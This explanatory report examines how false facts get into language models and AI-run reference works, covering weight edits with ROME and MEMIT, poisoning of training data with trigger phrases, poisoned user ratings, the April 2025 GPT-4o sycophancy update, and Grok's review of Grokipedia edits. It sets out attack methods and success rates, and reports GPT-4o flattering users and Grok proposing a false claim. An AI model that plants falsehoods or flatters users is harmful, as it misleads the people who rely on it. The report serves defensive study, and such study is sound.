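If the model rejects any event later than its training when it doesn't search, B, its accuracy without searching, is 0 for true events and 1 for invented ones. Suppose it searches 70% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases. It then gets 63% of true events right and 93% of invented ones. Not searching therefore causes errors only on true events.

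Searching helps only if reliable pages exist and the model uses them. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned media more often than its successful ones did. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. NPR also describes unpublished work by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich. Wack found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as might happen with questions about a small museum. Fact-checks in a model's training data can also improve its answers, so some of the chatbots' success against propaganda may come from what they had already learned about similar campaigns. NPR tested every chatbot with web access, so its results don't show how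 much searching and training each contributed.

### Matching true and false claims for surprise

Researchers would need true and false claims that are equally surprising to the model to test whether it can recognise a true update. The surprise of a claim is −log q(v), where q(v) is the probability the model gave to the claimed answer v before seeing the claim. Without this matching, a model could score well by accepting any claim to which it had already assigned a high probability.

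Parts of such a test already exist. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs misleading statements with correct ones that have the same style, type of source and approximate level of confidence. It doesn't match them on the probability the model assigned to each answer beforehand. *Evidence Integration* measures that probability, but its problems, such as sums and physics questions, have answers that a model can work out.

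A full experiment could start with real changes that happened after a model's training ended, such as appointments of museum directors. For each one, the researchers would invent an appointment at a similar museum where the director hadn't changed, and choose an equally surprising name. They would present both claims in the same wording under four conditions: with no source or search, with the sender's record, with web search, and with both. Repeating some claims in different styles would show whether style alone changes the result. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) provides an example, with six versions of one source's message that range from a bare claim to irrelevant technical jargon.

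The main result for each condition would be

D = P(accept | true) − P(accept | false),

calculated for claims of equal surprise. A model that accepts everything scores 0, and so does one that rejects everything. With about 400 claims of each kind, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points.

If D were close to 0 without a source or search, operators could not rely on the model's own judgement to decide which surprising claims to accept, however well it defended facts that never change. A clearly positive D would mean that the model could use other knowledge, such as that Okafor was close to retirement or that Lindqvist had been the deputy director. If D rose when the researchers added the sender's record, that would support letting models weigh sources. If D rose only with search, the operator should have the system look up each surprising claim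 before accepting or rejecting it.

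## How easily can false facts be put into a shared model?

Looking up surprising claims protects a model only from claims that arrive as edit requests. An attacker can avoid the check by changing the model's weights, planting text where its developer collects training data, or rating its answers. Few people can access the weights of a commercial model, but anyone can download an open model and edit the copy. An attacker needs only access to the public web to plant text and a user account to rate answers.

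### Changing the weights

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) put false claims into five open models with seven or eight billion weights each. Some were commonsense falsehoods, such as that vaccines contain microchips. Others were obscure and technical, such as that osteoblasts (cells that build bone) impede myelination (the insulation of nerve fibres). The table shows averages over the five models. "Direct" is how often a model repeated the claim when asked about it directly, and "other name" is how often it did so when the question used a synonym, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

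| Method | Commonsense, direct | Obscure, direct | Commonsense, other name | Obscure, other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74% | 65% | 50% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 60% | 51% | 49% | 32% |
| Claim placed in the prompt | 92% | 89% | 85% | 53% |

False commonsense claims were easier to insert than obscure ones, mainly because the edits more often still worked when a question used a different name for the subject. On direct questions the difference was under 10 points, and in two of the five models ROME inserted obscure claims more often than commonsense ones. A model may not link two technical terms that mean the same thing, in which case an edit attached to one won't reach the other. That limitation would do little to protect the Harbour Museum, since people rarely call it anything else. Success also varied between models, with ROME working for 90% of the commonsense claims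 on Llama 3 but only 45% on Alpaca. Placing the claim in the prompt worked best, but it affects only conversations whose prompts the attacker controls.

Chen and colleagues also injected prejudiced sentences, such as one stating that the poor performer in a maths class is female. After ROME edits, one version of Mistral 7B gave the prejudiced answer to 88% of direct questions about gender, up from 12%. In Llama 3, injecting a single prejudiced sentence about gender also raised bias scores on race, religion and sexual orientation.

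Part of this wider effect may simply be that the model guesses more often. The test asks questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and it counts every answer except "unknown" or similar as biased. The edit replaced "unknown" with "female", so it may have taught the model to guess as well as to repeat a stereotype. Editing in a definite answer to a harmless unanswerable question would help separate the two effects.

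*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several earlier collections of false, biased and unsafe edits into one benchmark. Each cell below gives the percentage of false facts that a model adopted, followed by locality, the percentage of unrelated answers that stayed the same. Before editing, the models scored 21% to 24% on the first measure.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
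|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99 / 42 | 87 / 50 | 99 / 41 |
| MEMIT | 72 / 37 | 90 / 44 | 99 / 42 |
| WISE | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| IKE (facts placed in the prompt) | 60 / 64 | 78 / 66 | 87 / 55 |

In a related test, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 adopted more than 90% of the false facts supplied in their prompts. This is evidence that stronger models follow what is in their prompts, not that an outsider can change their weights.

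Models often failed to use the injected facts when answering related questions. In one test, Llama 3 repeated every fact that ROME had edited, but its accuracy on questions that combined an edited fact with others rose only from 16% to 21%. For example, a model edited to name Lindqvist instead of Okafor as the museum's director might still give Okafor's nationality when asked where the director comes from. An auditor could use such follow-up questions to look for planted facts, although edits made in good faith have the same weakness.

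Edits that reflected real changes in the world seemed to do better on these combined questions than edits that introduced invented ones. With ROME on Llama 3, accuracy was 46% for real changes and 21% for invented ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that models integrate plausible facts more easily. However, 76% of the questions about real changes needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the others, so the questions about real changes may have been easier.

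### Why one edit can escape notice

A developer who checks a model's general ability will probably not notice a single false edit. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to insert one piece of misinformation into Llama 3, its score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 35.8% to 35.2% on a test of general knowledge. Edits that corrected errors had similarly small effects, so a developer can't infer an editor's motives from these scores either.

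Mao and colleagues also report small changes, about one point on most tests. Their figures for biased edits match Chen and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence on that point.

General scores barely move even though ROME's locality is only 42%. Locality falls whenever an answer changes, even from one wrong answer to another, whereas a general test counts only correct answers. Locality questions also tend to be closer to the edited fact than questions in a general test, which cover a much wider range of subjects.

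Small effects can still add up. Suppose each edit changes 0.1% of a model's answers, independently of earlier edits. The share of answers that remain intact after k edits is

0.999ᵏ,

which is 99.9% after one edit, 90% after 100 and 37% after 1,000. On a test of 1,000 questions, the first edit would change about one answer, which nobody would investigate.

Real damage is less regular than this. Youssef and colleagues' position paper on the dangers of editing describes research in which certain single ROME edits ruined a model's output, though a revised version of the method avoided this. In other studies, long series of ROME or MEMIT edits eventually made models unusable. Batches of contradictions similarly did wide damage in Clemente and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who wants to plant one false claim about the museum needs only one edit, so the damage caused by large batches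 wouldn't reveal the attack.

### Passing on an edited model

Editing a private copy of an open model harms nobody until other people use it. Youssef and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily find users, because platforms such as Hugging Face let people download a model, change it and publish the result. The platforms don't check that the changes match the publisher's description. In the paper's hypothetical example, someone publishes a model that is better at summarising news but also contains edits promoting a political view. Users who noticed a false answer would probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake.

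The method MEND can edit ten facts in a seven-billion-weight Llama model in less than seven seconds, once an attacker has trained the helper network it requires. MEMIT needs no such network and takes under three minutes.

One objection is that most people use commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights outsiders can't edit. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer to run open models on their own computers, and that a journalist's readers may then receive the false fact without knowing a model was involved. An employee with access to a commercial model's weights could also edit them. These arguments concern what could happen and don't establish how many maliciously edited models are in circulation.

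People who want an unmodified model can download it from the developer and compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the published one. This doesn't work for a model that someone has openly adapted, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original. For those models, the position paper recommends verifying that the published weights result from the training the publisher describes. That would probably mean repeating or closely auditing the training, which few platforms could afford to do for every upload.

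### Planting text in the training data

An attacker who can't access a model's weights may still be able to influence its training text. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model stays about the same as models get larger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained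 on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' training text.

The figure of 250 may not apply to false facts. An unusual trigger phrase is unlikely to appear in clean documents, so they don't train the model to respond to it differently. But every document that names Okafor as the museum's director contradicts the claim that Lindqvist holds the job. The number of false documents needed could therefore grow with the training set for well-known facts, but stay small for a museum that few people write about. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect persists after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

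A model can learn false facts without a trigger, as Alber, Yang and colleagues showed with poisoned medical articles. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes an attack that uses misinformation collected from Facebook. The false relationship it introduces affects any answer on the subject.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment an attacker plants on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a model's training text. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training text. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to one million pages, which it describes as feasible for someone using automated tools.

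### How firmly a planted fact holds

A model may repeat a planted fact without using it in other tasks or defending it. *Believe It or Not* tested for all three behaviors with 24 false facts. For each fact, the team fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 model on 40,000 AI-written documents that assumed the fact was true, mixed with the same amount of ordinary web text. They gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, told it that it had recently learned something false, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

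Most of the facts survived these challenges. Facts given only in the prompt again proved easier to dislodge, and facts edited in with AlphaEdit rarely influenced related answers at all. The results depended on how plausible the false fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
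| A conceivable event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| A contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The last kind was the most fragile. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. This is probably because much of a model's other knowledge depends on basic facts. Much of what it has learned about orbits and satellites, for example, depends on the correct law of gravity, and documents promoting another law leave most of that knowledge in place. Almost nothing else depends on the name of a museum's director, so a false name is easier to insert.

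False facts also held more firmly after training when the model had assigned the false answer a higher probability beforehand. This relationship explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The team also trained simple classifiers to separate true from false facts using a smaller model's internal states. The classifiers missed all the false facts about events after the model's training and three of the five about earlier events. A false report of Lindqvist's appointment would belong to one of these two groups.

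These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that commonsense falsehoods took hold better than obscure ones, but that study measured only whether a model repeated a claim. Its commonsense falsehoods also included familiar rumours, such as the one about microchips, which probably appears many times in a model's training data, if only in articles rejecting it. It may be easy to make a model repeat a familiar rumour but hard to make it defend a claim that conflicts with much of its other knowledge.

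The model's beliefs were also equally strong whether the team rewrote the documents to credit well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. An operator who wants to accept or reject claims based on their source must therefore assess sources before training. After training, Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, rarely changed its position on the false facts even when it wrote more than a thousand tokens of analysis.

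False facts typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, many more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a trigger. If each web page has a 0.13% chance of success, an attacker would need to try between 1.5 and 7.7 million pages. This comparison is rough because the documents made up half of a short final round of training, whereas they would be a tiny fraction of a full training set. However, the plausible facts held just as well when the model was trained repeatedly on a smaller set of documents, and training sets often contain copies of the same text.

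### Rating a model's answers

Chatbot users can often mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some companies use these ratings in later training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user with no other access could teach a model a false fact this way. The user chooses the questions and ratings but can't write the answers, so the model has to produce the false statement before the user can reward it.

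The main tests used Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights, and 2,000 rated answers. A simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from an ordinary collection of feedback. The false facts were about invented things, such as an African animal called a wag. To establish an upper bound, the team first put the poisoned examples directly into the training set, which an ordinary user can't do.

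| Attacker's access | Poisoned examples | False option chosen in multiple choice | False answer to open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 5% | – |
| Training set | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |
| Questions and ratings only, weaker version | 200 of 2,000 | 51% | Mostly unchanged from before the attack |
| Questions and ratings only, stronger version | 200 of 2,000 | 65% | Mostly unchanged from before the attack |
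| Questions and ratings only, stronger version | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |

The multiple-choice questions had only two options, so a model that picked at random would choose the false one 50% of the time. The weaker attack therefore removed the model's preference for the truth but created almost no preference for the falsehood, while the stronger one created a moderate preference for the falsehood. Open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and the attack had little effect on the model's answers to them until half of all the feedback was poisoned.

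Fake financial news followed the same pattern. The model chose the false headline 81% of the time on multiple-choice questions, up from 34%, but its open-ended answers rarely changed. The attack was much better at spreading an insecure programming habit, which appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen a model's existing tendencies than introduce a new fact.

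The training method also mattered. These results come from KTO, which learns from answers rated individually as good or bad. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the team reports effects of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. They describe the two methods as comparable, but 11% is far below the 51% and 65% achieved with KTO.

### From a small test to a commercial service

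It is unclear how far these results apply to a service with many millions of users. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. But a real service may dilute poisoned ratings far more. In a pool of ten million, 200 would be one in 50,000. However, very few users ask about a small museum, so there might be no honest ratings to counter a false claim about its director.

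Providers can also filter feedback before using it. Two hundred similar conversations about one obscure subject would look suspicious if they came from a single account, and limiting the number of ratings per account would force an attacker to open more accounts. But filters are less reliable against careful attackers, and the ones Ju and colleagues tested did more harm than good against the subtlest trolls.

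A provider may also use ratings less directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the company has a model write new answers and scores them on several signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. A false claim about the museum would probably have to appear in these answers and score well despite being wrong. This makes an attack harder than in the experiment, where the model learned directly from the rated answers. Hillel and colleagues had no way to test the safeguards of commercial services, so their experiment can't show how large the risk is for a provider.

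### When ratings changed ChatGPT

There is better evidence that ratings can change how a deployed model behaves. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody can tell how much the ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy.

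OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The user trial was a poor check because it measured whether people liked the model, which the training already rewarded.

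Nobody was attacking ChatGPT, and the ratings changed its manner rather than a particular fact. This fits the finding that ratings strengthen habits more easily than they teach facts. The change could still affect factual answers, because a model that has learned to please users may be more likely to agree when one insists that Lindqvist runs the museum.

Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours and removed the whole update, including any improvements. It was possible only because the new behaviour was obvious across many conversations within days. A false answer about one museum would reach so few people that the provider might never learn of it.

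## Grokipedia and other systems that took facts from the public

Some companies have let the public influence an AI system more directly than through ratings. An early case was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from its conversations, and users could also tell it to repeat their words. Users soon got it to post racist messages and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The company had built in filters and tested Tay with different groups of users, but admitted that it had overlooked this kind of attack. Many of the worst posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so the case is weak evidence that a model can learn falsehoods from its users within hours.

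Meta was more careful with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to the American public in August 2022. Users could rate each reply and explain what was wrong with it, but Meta saved this feedback for later training instead of updating the bot immediately. That left time to look for trolls with filters like the ones Ju and colleagues tested. Meta also asked users to agree not to provoke offensive replies. Even so, within days people had got the bot to repeat conspiracy theories and claim that Donald Trump was still president. These claims probably came from its training or from web pages, since it hadn't been trained on the users' feedback yet.

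On Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, a model decides which of the public's corrections to accept, whereas neither of the two companies discussed earlier used its model to judge individual facts.

### How Grokipedia handles a request

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. It began with about 885,000 articles produced by the company's model, Grok, which had copied many of them from Wikipedia. By August 2026 it had over six million. Readers can't change an article themselves, but they can ask Grok to. Hart (2025), in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, written for *The Verge*, and DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, written for *Lawfare*, describe the procedure:

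1. A registered user highlights a passage and fills in a form that summarises the change. The user can also supply new text and sources.
2. The request joins a public log attached to the article, with the status "in review".
3. Grok changes the status to "approved" or "rejected" and gives its reasons.
4. Once Grok has put an approved change into the article, the status becomes "implemented".

An approved claim can also reach people who never visit the site, because other AI systems use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis by the web analytics firm Ahrefs, which found that AI systems cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. The same analysis found roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

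*Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) points out that users can't see the criteria Grok applies. They can read its reasons, but these aren't always consistent. On Musk's page, a user asked for verification of a quotation that linked the fall of Rome to low birth rates, and Grok rejected the request as unnecessary. Hart found that Grok accepted a similar request in different words and added the kind of information it had called unnecessary.

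A dishonest user could exploit this by rewording a false claim until one version passes. If each version had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But Hart's example is a single pair of requests, and the wording may not have caused the difference, since a language model can answer identical requests differently. Hart also found that Grok had rejected repeated requests to understate the Holocaust's death toll.

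### Who sends the requests

Two groups of researchers have studied large numbers of Grok's decisions. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by the Tow Center, which collected edits from a live feed on the site. DiResta and Robertson later collected the logs of individual pages, mostly popular ones, and found 225,496 requests on 34,519 pages.

| | Tow Center | DiResta and Robertson |
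|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Share of requests that came from Grok | Over three-quarters, after a surge in December | 57.8% over the whole period |
| Share that Grok approved | 70% of human requests, two-thirds of its own | 76.5% of factual edits, before reviewing stopped in April |

Grok sent requests to itself, apparently prompted by trending topics and news on X, Musk's social network. The two figures for its share are compatible because the later one also covers the weeks before the surge and the months after Grok stopped sending requests.

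Grok rejects a third of its own requests, but this is a weak check, because whatever leads a model to propose a false claim may also lead it to accept one. On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of new files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's page that the files had never mentioned him, although the newest batch mentioned him several times. CJR describes the proposal but not Grok's decision on it.

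In the first few months, half of all decisions came within about three minutes, according to the Tow Center's data. A model can search the web in that time, but other people have almost no time to object before a claim is accepted.

More than half of the human contributors sent only one request, while 13 people sent nearly 40,000, or 42.6% of all human requests. The most active sent over 8,000, covering about 4,000 pages. An operator could build a detailed record of how reliable each of these 13 people is, as supporters of judging claims by their source recommend, but would learn little about most of the others this way. These 13 people also have a large influence on a shared reference work. If Grok had approved 70% of the most active user's requests and 5% of those were wrong, that user would have added about 280 errors.

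Some requests come from people correcting articles about themselves. An author writing in Prospect found that Grokipedia had invented a subtitle for their first book, and sent a correction with a citation for Grok to check. In *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), DiResta describes asking Grok to remove a false claim about 22 million tweets from her biography. She called about two-thirds of the biography fantastic and the rest "insane". The subject of an article usually knows the truth better than any other source, but also has a motive to remove accurate criticism.

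### Why an acceptance rate isn't an accuracy rate

A reviewer who approves 76.5% of requests could have very good or very bad judgement. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 850 of them are true. Each of the three imaginary reviewers below accepts 765 requests.

| Reviewer | True requests accepted | False requests accepted | Share of accepted requests that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only true requests | 765 | 0 | 100% |
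| Decides at random | 650 | 115 | 85% |
| Accepts every false request | 615 | 150 | 80% |

The random reviewer and the best reviewer approve the same share of requests, but the random one adds 115 falsehoods to the encyclopedia and the best one adds none. Even the worst reviewer accepts mostly true requests, because most of the requests it receives are true.

Someone would have to check a random sample of accepted requests against reliable sources to tell these reviewers apart. No published study appears to have done this for Grokipedia. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of true claims to within about five percentage points. Researchers would also need a sample of rejected requests to learn how often Grok rejects true claims.

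DiResta and Robertson report that 97% of requests were factual corrections, and argue that spam therefore can't explain why reviewing stopped. But they identified factual corrections by the tag "UPDATE_INFORMATION", which describes the kind of change requested but doesn't show whether the new information is true.

The share of rejected requests doesn't show how many were false either, since reviewers reject edits for many other reasons. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users review each other's suggested edits. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) classified 690 rejected edits by hand and found that about a quarter introduced incorrect or harmful changes. More than half made little improvement, and about a fifth misused the edit form to ask questions or leave comments. Grok also rejects claims that nobody disputes. When Representative Alexandria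 Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok proposed adding this to her page and then rejected it as "minor interpersonal conflict".

There is more evidence about errors in Grokipedia's articles themselves. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the article about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". He found none in Wikipedia's article about him, but that was only about an eighth as long. Adair also recounts in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) that a second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. This is the same kind of mistake as confusing the Harbour Museum with the Harbour Gallery.

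*Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that Grokipedia said the singer Feist's father had died in May 2021 but cited an article from 2017, which could not have supported the claim. Human checkers also make mistakes. PolitiFact, which published Tuquero's article, later withdrew one of the errors it had listed because Grokipedia had been right.

These errors may have nothing to do with public requests, since Grok wrote most of the text that differs from Wikipedia's. But Grok also judges the requests, and the errors are a reason to doubt those judgements, as is its choice of sources. *What did Elon change* (2025) found that 85.5% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable", and 21.7% cite one they have blacklisted. A single weak citation may do little harm in a long article, but a user who wants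 to plant a false claim could cite the same kind of source, and Grok might well accept it.

### Five months without decisions

Grok stopped reviewing requests in late April 2026. On the page about ChatGPT, it approved 12 requests submitted on 24 April, but every later one was still "in review" in August. To test the system, DiResta and Robertson asked it to add a fact that nobody could dispute to SpaceX's page, that the company had sold shares to the public for the first time in June. Neither their request nor similar ones from other users received a decision. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

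The company made no announcement, so readers had no warning that articles were out of date. Even a correct, well-sourced report that a museum had a new director would have had no effect.

By August, 13,002 requests were waiting. Users had sent an average of 216 a week since April, or about 3,000 in total. If both figures cover the same pages, around 10,000 requests must have been waiting before the halt. The three-minute median would then make the system look better than it was, because it counts only requests that received a decision.

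The record of past decisions had also become unreliable. Each request is attached to the passage the user highlighted, and Grok appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Where a passage had disappeared, the log changed earlier approvals to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". For example, the Tow Center's archive lists ten approved requests from launch week for the page about the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their changes.

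This relabelling probably affected the 76.5% approval rate too. DiResta and Robertson collected their data after the rewrite, so some requests that Grok originally approved may count as rejections. The relabelling would also make rollback harder, because an operator who discovered that a user had been lying would need to know which of that user's claims had entered the encyclopedia, and the log could wrongly list them as rejected.

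Reviewing resumed in late September. On 1 October, *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported a new version with a redesigned home page and live-edits page. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noticed that Grokipedia now recorded deaths since April and described Andy Burnham as prime minister instead of mayor of Greater Manchester. Many errors remained on less prominent pages. Adair's article, published a month later, describes Grokipedia as often out of date. It is unclear whether Grok has ruled on the 13,002 requests that were waiting in August.

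### How Wikipedia reviews edits

On Wikipedia, by contrast, anyone can change most articles immediately, and other people then decide whether the change should stay. A false edit naming Lindqvist as director would appear at once, but any reader who noticed it could restore the earlier version. If editors disagreed, they could argue on the article's public discussion page. Volunteer administrators can block accounts that keep adding false claims. They can also protect a page so that only certain accounts can edit it, as they have done with the pages on Hitler and the Second World War, which Hart used to compare the two sites.

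Carlini and colleagues found that editors reverse about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Other bad edits can take longer. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) examined edits that new users made during a 14-day window. Of 16,381 article edits that were eventually reversed, 12,666 (about 77%) lasted less than 48 hours. These weren't all vandalism, and the newcomers reversed 1,375 themselves, mostly to correct small mistakes or remove tests.

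The researchers could trace 98.6% of the reversed edits to the change that undid them. Wikipedia keeps every version of an existing page, so an outsider can work out who added a claim, who removed it and how long it lasted. But DiResta and Robertson had to compare Grokipedia's current log with another group's archive to find out that past decisions had changed.

Wikipedia's figures have a similar weakness to Grokipedia's approval rate. They measure how quickly editors reversed edits they objected to, and some of those edits may have been correct. They also leave out false claims that nobody noticed, so a planted claim about a small museum could stay for months without affecting the average.

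Wikipedia's editors also seem to respond more to news than Grokipedia's. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compared edits to 845 pages that had been edited at least twice on each site between 27 October and 24 November 2025. On Wikipedia, the pages with the largest share of editors were often about people who had just died or taken office, such as Sanae Takaichi, Japan's new prime minister. Grokipedia's contributors gave those pages comparatively little attention and concentrated on Musk, his companies and long-running controversies.

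Grokipedia had just begun to accept requests, so its contributors' interests may have changed since. If they haven't, Grokipedia will receive fewer reports of the changes that most often make an article out of date, however well Grok judges the requests.
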